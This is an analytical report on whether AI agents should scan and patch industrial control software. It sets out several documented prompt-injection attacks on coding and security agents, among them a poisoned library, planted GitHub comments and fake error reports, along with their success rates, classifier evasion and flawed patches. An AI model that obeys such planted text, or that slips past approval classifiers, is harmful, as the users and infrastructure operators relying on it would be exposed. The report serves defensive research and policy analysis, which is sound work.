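- It can reach a security-critical environment, which includes the machine it runs on, configuration files and remote services.
- An automated process uses its output without first checking that output for harmful content.
- Its output informs decisions that are critical to security or safety.

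The last condition makes the rule very strict. Suppose an agent can only read an open-source library and write a report. If an engineer uses the report to decide which flaws to fix first, the agent has informed a security decision, so the rule forbids this use. The rule would therefore allow hardly any useful security scans of outside code.

A scan of a supplier's own product often takes in open-source parts and text from outsiders, so the rule can apply even when the supplier's own code is trusted. More generally, the institute advises organisations not to use agents in critical infrastructure or cyber defence, and it makes no exception for trusted code. Elsewhere it only asks governments to reconsider deployment until they can fully account for the risks.

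AI Now also claims that there is little to gain from defensive agents. It calls the AI companies' statements about AI's value to attackers dubious and unproven, and argues that this makes the agents' risks hard to justify. Events have weakened this argument, notably the British tests of OpenAI's models in December. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by the US Congress's audit office, describes real cases, including an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords. AI Now's claim that agents are easy to hijack does not depend on any of this.

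### Where they agree and where they part

The agencies and AI Now reach different conclusions but share several concerns. Both treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, warn against giving agents broad access to critical systems, and doubt that people can watch agents closely for long. The Australian directorate lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks and tells buyers to ask how a vendor prevents analysts from trusting the AI too readily.

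The table applies each position to four possible uses. Neither the agencies nor AI Now have ruled on these exact cases.

| Use of the agent | The agencies' advice | AI Now's advice |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier scans its own code, and engineers review the findings | Encouraged, with limited access | Against it; the detailed rule might allow it if everything the agent reads is trusted |
| A supplier scans an open-source library, and the agent runs code in a sandbox | Acceptable if the supplier isolates the agent and limits its access | Against it |
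| An operator's agent installs patches on office computers | Only for narrow, preapproved and reversible changes; a person approves the rest | Against it |
| An agent loads new software onto a working PLC | Not a low-risk task; at the least, a person must approve it after thorough testing | Against it |

The expected harm from a hijacked agent is the chance of a hijack multiplied by the damage it would do. AI Now focuses on the chance and argues that nobody can make it small enough. The agencies accept that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and try to limit the damage instead. If an agent can reach only a disposable test machine, a successful hijack may do no more harm than the loss of an afternoon's work. The two positions are closest on PLCs because damage there is hard to limit.

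The main dispute is therefore over how strong the isolation is. The agencies' approach works for suppliers if sandboxes usually contain the agent, even though every model remains open to prompt injection. If a capable attacker can regularly escape the sandbox, the limits on use restrict agents much less than they appear to, and AI Now's position is much stronger.

AI Now is less convincing when it argues that restrictions remove the benefit. Dragos used isolated copies and its normal patch cycle, and still finished its largest scan in three days. This is partly because approving a finished patch is one decision that an engineer can take time over, whereas approving every command can mean hundreds of interruptions in a single task.

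Some supporters of AI defence have a different objection to human approval, which is that it is too slow. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) calls for defensive agents that "can reason and react faster than any human". That speed is important when an attacker is already inside a network, but it matters much less for patches. In the earlier example, the utility was still exposed for five weeks after an agent had sped up the supplier's work, and a careful two-day review by an engineer would add little to that.

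### The cost of refusing

The most common reply to AI Now is that refusing AI leaves flaws open to attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. On this view, an organisation that keeps agents out still faces the risk it already had, and that risk is growing.

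The strength of the reply depends on the kind of flaw. If a flaw is already public and a patch exists, the operator needs staff, a maintenance window and perhaps a spare controller, but it does not need an agent to find or repair the flaw. An agent could help decide which patches to install first, but refusing to use an agent is not the main reason such flaws stay open. The reply is stronger when a flaw is known but has no patch. Open-source maintainers already have a backlog of such flaws, and an agent that drafts good patches would help them clear it.

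The case for limited use is even stronger for flaws that defenders have not found. A supplier cannot apply a compensating control, such as separating networks, to a specific weakness it doesn't know about. Fuzzing and human review will find some of these flaws, but Mozilla's experience with Firefox suggests that they miss many.

A utility that refuses to run agents itself can also benefit from them by installing updates that a supplier's agent helped to write, without giving any AI system access to its network. The agencies' advice allows this, but AI Now's warning covers suppliers as well. If suppliers followed AI Now's advice, they would have to find and repair the same flaws with people and older tools. AI Now does not estimate how many flaws would go unrepaired as a result.

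## The case for putting engineering controls before patching

Many control-system engineers think faster patches would do little for their equipment, because a supplier that writes an update in an hour doesn't help much if the plant can install updates only once a year. They would first keep attackers away from vulnerable equipment, add protection that works even when software fails, and make sure staff can run the plant by hand. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), the consultant Patrick Miller argues that operators have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move, but they can control which devices are reachable from the internet.

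This view holds that putting engineering controls first does the most good, but it doesn't rule out agents at suppliers. Most of the companies that make the case also sell firewalls, monitoring or engineering services, so they gain if operators believe it. NIST, the US standards agency, sells none of these, and its guidance supports much of the technical argument.

### How a patch reaches working equipment

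NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) explains why plant systems can rarely install an update and restart overnight, as an office computer can. Many industrial processes run continuously, so a restart can stop production. Both the supplier and the operator need to test an update thoroughly, and the operator has to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, so its operating system may stop receiving patches while the equipment is still in use.

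Suppose the maker of a power plant's turbine controls releases an update. The plant's engineers check whether they have the affected version and whether the supplier has approved the update for their configuration. They then test it on matching equipment, ideally a spare controller with the same firmware (the device's built-in software) and the same control program. *Patch Management*, a guide to the process, calls for a full backup before installation and a plan for returning to the old version. The engineers install the update during a maintenance window and check that everything still works. If the update fails on the test equipment, they keep the old software and use a compensating control. Rosemond explains in *Security Patch Management* that US grid rules let an operator write a mitigation plan instead of applying a patch.

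Restoring a system can be harder than it sounds. Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger (2026) point out in *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* that the original installation media for some systems may no longer exist. To restart a production line, engineers also need the controller settings and PLC programs, and they have to restore everything in the right order.

Railway signalling adds a certification problem. Signalling software has to prevent collisions, so an independent assessor reviews the evidence that it is safe. *Rule-based Anomaly Detection for Railway Signalling Networks* (2020) warns that frequent security updates can invalidate a system's certification unless its designers have planned for them. One solution is to put the security functions in a separate "shell" around the safety functions, so that engineers can update the shell without recertifying the whole system. *A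 Security Architecture for Railway Signalling* (2020) describes such a design, in which operators test changes in a simulated environment first and can adjust the filters that guard the signalling equipment while they wait for a patch.

Medical equipment has a similar constraint. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, explains that it is often certified only for a fixed set of software. A hospital that finds a flaw in a scanner's operating system therefore has to wait for an update that the certification covers, and then find a time when no patient needs the scanner. Old software contributed to the damage when the WannaCry worm hit Britain's National Health Service in 2017, when some of its machines still ran Windows XP.

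Patching a factory line is often difficult because its parts depend on one another. Verve Industrial's *OT Patch Management* describes an update to the software that engineers use to program controllers. The updated software may not work with the controllers until they have new firmware too. In that case, engineers cannot reprogram the line until the firmware is updated, which can require an outage. Testing would reveal the problem, but Rockwell Automation's *OT Patch Management* notes that a dedicated test environment may not exist.

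### Long waits and poor advice

Most figures on patching delays in industry are estimates by people who work there. Solsona Zea and colleagues, whose company sells OT security engineering, write that maintenance windows may be months apart or come once a year. Palo Alto Networks' *Protecting OT Environments from Frontier AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) also gives a timescale of months, and the company sells a product meant to protect equipment in the meantime. Suppliers cause some of the delay. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that in several incidents the company told suppliers about flaws attackers were already exploiting, then waited more than 90 days for a public warning.

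Operators often have no patch to install. Dragos found that 25 percent of the advisories it examined in 2025 offered neither a patch nor another way to reduce the risk. A Dragos press release put the figure at 26 percent and said that a quarter of the flaws the company reviewed in public databases had the wrong severity score. An operator who trusted those scores could use a scarce outage to patch the wrong device. Dragos sells OT monitoring and its own advice on flaws, so it benefits if the public advice looks poor.

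Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, have less to gain commercially. Their team, funded by the US Energy Department, checked all 1,391 flaws that CISA then listed as exploited in real attacks. Only 13.4 percent came with specific instructions for protecting a system without patching it. Another 5 percent came with advice too general to use, and the rest had none. Most of the list concerns ordinary software such as Windows and web browsers, but the researchers estimated that about 65 percent of the entries could plausibly affect OT.

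Even when a fix exists, it may not reach the equipment. BeyondMachines' *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 CPU Family has 63 Vulnerabilities, no current fix available* describes flaws that a family of Siemens PLCs inherited from third-party components. One of these is curl, which Anthropic has scanned. An agent can help curl's maintainers repair their code in an afternoon, but the PLC remains vulnerable until Siemens builds the repair into new firmware and the operator installs it.

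Few industrial flaws seem to need an emergency patch. Dragos judged that 3 percent required immediate action in 2025, that operators could handle 71 percent with compensating controls or wait for the next maintenance cycle, and that 27 percent did not justify any work. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) found confirmed real-world attack code for only 29 of 2,203 high- or critical-severity flaws from 2024 and 2025. EmberOT, like Dragos, sells OT security. These figures predate this autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the share of flaws needing emergency patches could grow as AI makes it easier to write attacks for obscure equipment.

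### Protection that does not wait for a patch

The most common compensating control is to separate the control network from everything else. In the pumping-station example, the utility could put the vulnerable program behind a firewall that accepts connections only from its own pumping stations. An intruder on the office network would then have no direct way to send the overlong message. Lee also recommends "virtual patching", in which a firewall inspects traffic and blocks known attacks. Here the firewall would drop any message longer than the program can hold. The flaw would remain, but the utility would not have to change the program. Lee works for Cisco, which sells such firewalls.

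Other protections rely on hardware. A data diode lets readings leave the plant but physically prevents anything from coming back. OPSWAT, which promotes the devices, argues that this removes the route for remote commands altogether. It also blocks remote updates, so someone has to bring patches in another way. Some PLCs have a physical mode switch. Nozomi Networks' *These Iranian-Affiliated Attackers Didn't Need a Zero Day* advises operators to set it to "run", which blocks remote changes to the controller. A hijacked patching agent could not turn the switch, although an attacker might still send harmful commands that the existing program accepts.

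Plants with dangerous processes often have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that shuts the process down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. NIST describes systems that are completely independent of the normal controls, and newer ones that are less independent because they communicate with those controls. A safety system can prevent an explosion even if an attacker controls the PLC, but because it works by stopping the process, it can't keep the electricity or water flowing. To keep them flowing, the operator needs spare equipment or people who can work the valves by hand.

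Recent attacks support putting engineering controls before patching. In August, the US government warned of AI-generated scripts that targeted Siemens S7 controllers. Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* explains that no single patch would stop the attackers, because they were exploiting known weaknesses and needless exposure to the internet. Palo Alto Networks' *The Water-Sector Reckoning Is Here* blames attacks on water systems on reachable controllers, unchanged passwords and networks with no internal barriers. Both companies sell security products, but Siemens' *SSB-104599* (2026) gives similar advice, telling customers to keep devices updated and to disconnect them from poorly protected networks.

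Nobody knows exactly how much equipment is exposed. Miller cites a count of 134,000 industrial control hosts on the internet, while Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of "OT-related devices" at nearly 20 million. The second figure is about 150 times the first, so the two counts must use very different definitions.

The best argument for network separation is that it also protects against flaws nobody has found. A patch removes one flaw from one product, while a firewall can block the route to hundreds of devices, whatever flaws they have. Huff and colleagues worked out alternatives to patching for 198 flaws and proposed network separation most often. However, they rated the measures' effectiveness by judgement and did not test them in a plant.

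### A one-hour fix and a nine-month wait

Suppose someone reports a flaw in a chemical plant's controllers 39 weeks before the plant's next outage. The supplier's agent writes a correct fix in an hour, where the supplier's engineers would have taken six weeks. Either way, the supplier tests the fix for another two weeks before publishing the patch and a description of the flaw. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* gives a median of 24 days between the disclosure of a flaw and a public exploit in 2025, so assume that an exploit appears here 24 days after the supplier publishes.

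| | Engineers write the fix | The agent writes the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fix ready | Week 6 | First hour |
| Supplier publishes the patch | Week 8 | Week 2 |
| Attack code becomes public | About week 11 | About week 5 |
| Plant installs the patch | Week 39 | Week 39 |
| Total time with the flaw | 39 weeks | 39 weeks |
| Time with the flaw and public attack code | About 28 weeks | About 34 weeks |

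The agent has saved the supplier six weeks of work, but it has not changed the date of the outage, the tests the plant must run or the number of engineers available to run them. The plant still has the flaw for 39 weeks, and anyone can download a working attack for six weeks longer than before.

The patch helps attackers write an exploit, because a new length check in one function of the firmware would show them where the flaw is and what kind of message triggers it. With open-source components, they can read the fix as soon as it appears in the public code, sometimes long before anyone announces a flaw. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) warns that such gaps give attackers time to analyse the change. Users may also hear about a patch late. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) found that GitHub reviewed one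 group of advisories a median of 28 days after the patch, and describes this period as a race between attackers and reviewers.

The example is unfavourable to the agent in some respects. Many flaws never attract public attack code. If attackers already know about this one, an earlier advisory gives the plant six more weeks to use a firewall rule. The supplier could also send customers a firewall rule before publishing the patch.

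Other plants may benefit much more. Suppose the supplier has many customers, each with one outage a year, and the outages are spread evenly over the calendar. About one plant in nine has its outage in the six weeks between the agent's release date and the engineers'. If those plants can test the patch in time, they install it a year earlier. The others gain nothing, but on average customers have the flaw for six weeks less, so the agent's speed is still valuable.

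### When compensating controls fail

Supporters of faster patching can reply that compensating controls are often documented but not enforced. Dragos found poor separation between IT and OT in 81 percent of its assessments, and 73 percent of the incidents it has handled involved stolen credentials for remote access. Its customers may not be typical, but other practitioners describe the same problems. Solsona and colleagues explain that permanent connections for suppliers and support staff can bypass a carefully designed network. Lee warns that staff and contractors looking for shortcuts connect systems that are supposed to be isolated, and that these temporary links tend to stay in place.

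John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, objects in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that operators cannot isolate certain old systems without serious disruption. The article also cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

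These objections are serious because they mean the engineers' remedy is slow too. Solsona and colleagues acknowledge that getting the basics right across many sites usually takes years. A small water utility without enough staff to install patches probably cannot redesign its network either. Still, taking an exposed controller off the public internet is a much smaller job than rebuilding a network, and it would stop many of the attacks seen this year. It makes sense to do that first and install patches when an outage allows.

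Claroty's *Value of Gold Eagle Vulnerability Clearinghouse is Coordination* says that AI already helps to decide which flaws matter most, though Claroty sells tools for this purpose. CISA published 508 industrial advisories in 2025. If Dragos's figure of 3 percent needing immediate action applied to them, about 15 would have been that urgent. An AI system that picked out those 15 could save an operator more work than one that wrote every patch in an hour. The first system would not need permission to change anything, but it would need a list of the plant's equipment and a map of its networks, which would also be useful to an attacker.

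An agent could also prepare for an outage by running the new firmware on a spare controller and comparing its behaviour with that of the old version. The patch would still have to wait for the outage, but the test could help engineers be ready to install it then. The test could miss problems if the test equipment behaves differently from the plant's equipment. For example, a simulated valve may respond faster than a rusty one.

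The agent's speed might be most useful for virtual patches, since an operator can often change a firewall rule without stopping the plant. But a bad rule could block a legitimate command to close a valve. An agent with permission to change the firewall would also control the barrier meant to protect the plant, so an engineer should review its rules as carefully as they would a software patch.

AI companies, government agencies, AI Now and control-system engineers disagree on five questions: whether the code an agent reviews can hijack it; whether its patches are correct and safe from tampering; what would happen if a compromised agent or a bad update reached essential services; whether isolation, limited access and human approval can contain the damage; and which rules apply to these tools and who checks them. The engineers' priorities matter most where the consequences are physical and hard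 to reverse. Rules determine whether operators have to rely on a supplier's own answers to these questions.

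## Can the code under review take control of the agent?

Yes, researchers have repeatedly used documentation, web pages, error reports and comments in tests to make security and coding agents run commands that their users never requested. The success rates range from zero to more than 90 percent, and much of the argument about these agents is over which results better predict what a determined attacker could do.

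### The Friendly Fire experiment

Milanov and Khlaaf of AI Now published their Friendly Fire experiment on 8 July 2026. They tested AI agents on a task that Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise, checking an open-source library for security flaws. They assumed an attacker who could change the library's files but had no access to the reviewer's computer, accounts or settings.

Attackers do compromise software libraries. The AI Now Institute points to this spring's compromise of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training AI models. A library's maintainer can also target its users. The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, planted an instruction for AI agents to delete the project's tests and code. Claude Code caught the instruction, but other agents did not.

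Milanov and Khlaaf ran Claude Code with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on standard Linux installations with automatic approval mode switched on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites approval fatigue, which also worries AI Now, as a reason for building the mode. Commands that the classifier doesn't rate as safe still go to the user. Codex's version, auto-review, is narrower. According to OpenAI, it examines only actions that go beyond what the sandbox already allows, and it is meant to block actions such as password theft and irreversible damage.

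The researchers added a malicious program, disguised as a harmless tool, to a copy of geopy, a Python library that looks up map coordinates. They also added a note to the documentation that made running the program look like a routine part of checking the project. Then they asked each agent, in one short sentence, to perform security testing on the library. The agent read the note, inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user, which gave the attacker remote code execution on the reviewer's machine.

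In the pumping-station example, the supplier might ask an agent to check an open-source library that its program uses to read messages. If someone had tampered with the library, the check itself would let the attacker in. AI Now adds that some companies update their libraries automatically and could have an agent review each new version, in which case the attack would start without anyone watching.

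The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 found that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither found them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli of Polygraf AI argues from this that a more capable and obedient agent may be better at carrying out any instruction it receives.

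The experiment proves that the attack is possible, but not how likely it is to succeed, because AI Now reports repeating it "numerous times, with success" without giving the number of attempts or failures. The researchers stopped once their program ran, without trying to gain more privileges or reach a second machine, and they did not test any infrastructure company's systems. The Hacker News reported that the program ran directly on the host computer without a sandbox, that users had to turn on the automatic modes themselves, and that there were no known cases of criminals using the attack.

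### Web pages, comments and error reports

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured how often attacks succeeded against CAI, an open-source agent that probes other people's systems for weaknesses. The agent visited a web server that the researchers controlled, and the server's reply contained instructions disguised as evidence of a flaw. They tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each against unprotected agents, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average.

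The researchers then protected CAI with isolated containers, a filter on incoming web content, a block on writing suspicious scripts, and checks on the agent's inputs and outputs. None of 140 attacks succeeded, but the researchers tested only attacks they already knew about, and they call the protection fragile. An earlier safeguard, which labelled web content as data, had backfired, apparently because the model took the label as a sign that the content was trustworthy.

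CAI's attackers gave fairly blunt orders, while Friendly Fire used a polite note in the documentation. Both worked for much the same reason. The harmful command looked like part of the agent's job. A security agent's work normally involves finding suspicious programs and running unfamiliar tools, so an attacker has many plausible excuses for such a command.

Outsiders can also reach an agent without changing any code. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how the security engineer Aonan Guan planted instructions in GitHub titles and comments and got agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal credentials. Anthropic's agent was built specifically for security reviews. The Anthropic and Google agents started work as soon as someone posted the text, so the victim did not have to do anything. For GitHub's Copilot, someone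 at the target first had to assign it the issue containing the instructions.

Attackers can also reach an agent through error reports. Many programs send their crash reports to a service called Sentry, using a key that is public by design, so anyone can submit a fake report. The firm Tenet Security planted commands in fake reports and waited for a developer to ask an agent to fix the latest errors. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet hijacked the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor with an 85 percent success rate, even when it told them to ignore untrusted data. The article does not give the number of tests. Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations that it considered exposed. An industrial supplier could have the same problem if its products report crashes over the internet and an agent reads the reports.

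### How often hijackings succeed

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the task the user gives the agent. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, hid malicious code in the test or configuration files of 20 real software projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary programming tasks. They counted an attack as successful if a secret they had planted on the machine reached a server they controlled. Over 1,920 runs, the attack succeeded 45.5 percent of the time when the task was to run the project's tests, 24.9 percent when it was to install the project, 14.8 percent when it was to add a feature, and 8.6 percent when it was to fix a bug.

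They attribute this to agents treating test files as equipment to use rather than something to inspect. Running tests was also the riskiest task when they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Code and another agent, OpenCode. This is a problem for scanning and patching agents, which have to run the software they examine. A human developer who ran the same tests would also have triggered the code, so the experiment partly tests whether an agent notices danger, not only whether text can control it.

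Zhu and colleagues also gave some of the agents explicit security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. Those agents warned their users more often, but there was no clear drop in how often the attacks succeeded. Many of the warnings came after the malicious code had run.

Newer models resist some attacks that worked on older ones. *GitInject* (2026) tested agents that review code automatically in live GitHub pipelines. When the attacker's text was in a project's file of standing instructions for AI agents, an attempt to steal an access token succeeded five times each against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but never against the newer Opus 4.7. OpenAI's models showed the same change between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. However, an attack meant to run up the victim's AI bill still succeeded five times against Opus 4.7.

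Researchers invented all of those attacks. To find out what people actually attempt, Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for instructions hidden from human readers. They found 43 attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items. The attacks were rare but targeted. Nineteen were aimed at projects run by six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nine named the target agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied how the project had set it up. The true number of attacks is higher because the search left out program code and visible text, such as Friendly Fire's note.

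Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks against five models newer than those in Friendly Fire, giving each model harmless imitation tools. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did not carry out any part of an attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, carried out all or part of eight attacks, or 19 percent. Companies are likely to choose small, cheap models for routine work such as sorting every new bug report, so Luna's result may apply to a common setup.

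Opus 5.5, one of the stronger models, returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, which stopped the attack but left the task undone. That might suit an attacker who only wants to keep a flaw hidden. GPT-5.6 Luna was most easily misled by text that tried to dictate its conclusion, for example by claiming that someone had already reviewed the issue. It followed four of those eight attacks. A scanning agent misled in the same way could report that vulnerable code was safe.

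These attackers had written their text for older agents and could not adjust it when it failed. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, built an attack specifically for Claude Code in auto mode with Opus 5 and published it in August. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. Yet an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic had found no successful attacks on the same model in the same mode, in 72 scenarios run ten times each. According to Willison (2026), Claude realised during Rehberger's attack that the machine had been compromised and tried to stop the malware, but the classifier, which had allowed the malware to start, blocked the command to stop it.

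Both results can be correct. When a test produces no successes in *n* independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible success rate at about 3/*n*, which is 0.4 percent for 720 runs. But ten runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike, so it may be more sensible to count 72 trials, which gives about 4 percent. Either figure applies only to attacks like those in the test, which did not include Rehberger's.

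### Can training remove the weakness?

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning give a mathematical argument for AI Now's view that no model update will solve the problem. A model interprets each token by weighing it against the others, a calculation called attention, which has this standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q describes the information relevant to each token, K describes the information available in the other tokens, and V holds the information the model can take from them. Multiplying Q by K gives a score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each K vector, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to one. The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so the model applies the same calculation to a sentence from an attacker's file as to a sentence from the user.

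This argument is weaker than it appears. The scores depend on what the model learned in training, so training can teach it to give little weight to instructions inside a file. The improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7 suggests that something like this is possible. But training only makes the model less likely to obey those instructions, whereas an operating system can be set to refuse every attempt to run a certain file.

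Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning compare prompt injection to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to treat ordinary text as program code. Cross-site scripting troubled web developers for two decades. The comparison is useful but perhaps too hopeful, because web developers have exact rules for marking text so that a browser will not run it, and there is no equally exact rule for language models.

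Without a defense that reliably blocks hijacking, an attacker can raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. Suppose each attempt to hijack an agent succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses illustrative values of *p*.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
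|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker with 100 independent attempts would probably get past an agent that resists 99 percent of attacks. The same calculation applies to an approval classifier. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 people used Claude Code while the company slipped in dangerous commands. The people caught 13.6 percent of them and the classifier caught 89 percent. If the classifier misses 11 percent of dangerous commands, ten independent attempts have about a 69 percent chance of getting at least one past it.

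Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same text to the same model again will often produce the same result. If one text in a hundred always worked and the others never did, an attacker who picked one at random and sent it 100 times would have only a 1 percent chance of success. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. If an engineer notices a suspicious file and blocks the account that posted it, later attempts from that account will fail.

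Claude Code and Codex are commercial products, so an attacker can practise on a private copy. AI Now notes that a model's answers show which parts of an attack it flags as suspicious, and the attacker can then change or remove those parts. The victim doesn't see the failed attempts, and the first attempt on the real target may already be likely to work. Rehberger's result is a better guide to this situation than an average over a fixed set of tests.

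One poisoned library can also reach many agents at once. Suppose 200 industrial suppliers scan it, and each scan has a 1 percent chance of getting the agent hijacked. On average, two suppliers lose control of a machine. If the scans are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one does. If every supplier uses the same model with the same settings and all the agents react identically, there is a 1 percent chance that the attacker hijacks all 200. Friendly Fire worked unchanged on four models from two companies, so using models from different companies may not make the scans as independent as hoped.

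AI Now is right that nobody can promise a model will reject every malicious instruction, but it doesn't follow that every agent is easy to hijack or that every hijacking does serious damage. Mahammadli blames the danger on a design in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. He recommends separating those powers.

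### What the companies and developers reply

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had answered ITPro's questions about Friendly Fire when it published its article. AI Now told both companies about the attack, although their disclosure policies don't cover it.

Anthropic, GitHub and Google all confirmed Guan's findings and paid him modest rewards of $100, $500 and $1,337 respectively. Anthropic rated the problem critical. The repairs were also modest. Google added warnings to its agent's instructions, and Anthropic removed one of its agent's tools. Guan objects that Anthropic should have left the agent only the tools a security review needs. He believes a modified attack would still work, though he did not attempt a full bypass of the fix. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the architecture. Sentry told Tenet that the fake error reports were "technically not defensible" and added a filter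 for one piece of text.

None of these companies claims to have eliminated prompt injection. OpenAI's account of how its staff use Codex describes an approach that does not depend on eliminating it. The company keeps the agent within technical limits, lets developers move quickly on low-risk actions, makes riskier actions explicit, and records what the agent does.

In *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, the most detailed reply to AI Now, the developer Vaughan accepts AI Now's view of the models but argues that Codex's default settings block most of the attack. Codex, he writes, asks the user before it runs a command, so the user would see the suspicious program's name first. If the user approved it, a sandbox would confine the program to the project's folder and cut it off from the network, so it could not send stolen data to the attacker. For unfamiliar code, he also suggests a fixed rule that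 stops the agent from running any script it finds in the project.

Vaughan's argument is a good answer to the attack as AI Now carried it out, since that attack needed an automatic approval mode. But he reports no test of his own, and he concedes that some risk remains if users switch on auto-review or approve commands without reading them. His rule against running a project's scripts would also hinder a scanning and patching agent, which often needs to run them.

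According to Hyrax, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team customers on 14 August, five weeks after AI Now published its attack. A supplier that wants to approve each command before it runs now has to choose that setting.

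## Are the patches correct, and can an attacker corrupt them?

An agent can write a bad patch even if nobody has hijacked it. In one of the strictest recent tests, the best agent stopped the original attack in 97 percent of cases, but its patch also stopped similar attacks and left the program working properly in only 59 percent. An attacker may be able to get a new weakness into a patch with just a misleading bug report, without taking over the agent's machine.

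A patch can turn out in four ways. The pumping-station program, with its missing length check, shows the differences:

- The patch closes the flaw. The program rejects every message that is too long and handles all others as before.
- The patch stops only the known attack. The agent might add a length check for sensor readings and miss the alarm messages, which reach the same copy operation by another route.
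- The patch breaks a function. It might reject long but valid messages, so that readings from the largest station disappear.
- The patch adds a new flaw, either by accident or because an attacker steered the agent.

A patch that breaks a function may leave a utility worse off than the original flaw did, since the broken function does harm even if nobody attacks.

### Stopping one attack is easier than closing the flaw

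Many tests of patching agents replay one attack and count the patch as a success if the program no longer crashes. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can overstate the agents' success. On SEC-bench, an older test of 300 publicly known flaws, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 percent of the tasks. But 81 percent of its patches changed code that was running at the moment of the crash, often even when the mistake was somewhere else.

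One of those flaws was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes packed data incorrectly, which then crashed the interpreter. The developers corrected the packing, while the agent added a check at the point of the crash. The agent's patch stopped the reported attack, but similar operations could still trigger the flaw, and some programs would now silently produce wrong results.

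Agents may also reproduce patches memorised from their training data. About 25 percent of their patches on SEC-bench closely matched patches that human developers had published years earlier. When the same models were given only the faulty code and no tools, the figure was 11 percent. The researchers could not inspect the models' training data, so the resemblance is strong evidence of memorisation but doesn't prove it. An agent that can reproduce an old patch may not be able to repair a new flaw.

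Shen and colleagues built their own test, PatchBench, by moving old flaws into newer versions of the same programs. They rewrote the surrounding code so that the published patches would no longer fit, and close matches to those patches fell almost to zero. They also chose flaws whose cause was not where the program crashed. PatchBench has 213 tasks from 32 open-source C and C++ projects. Each agent received the source code, a crash report, an input that caused the crash and the tools to build and run the program. It had no internet access and usually a budget of $5 per task.

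The researchers then fuzzed each program to collect more inputs that triggered the same flaw, along with harmless inputs. An acceptable patch had to stop every collected attack. On harmless inputs, the patched program had to give the same output as a version the researchers had repaired and checked by hand. It also had to pass the project's own tests and show no new memory errors.

| Agent and model | Stops the original attack | Stops all the attacks tried | Also passes the checks on normal behaviour |
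|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
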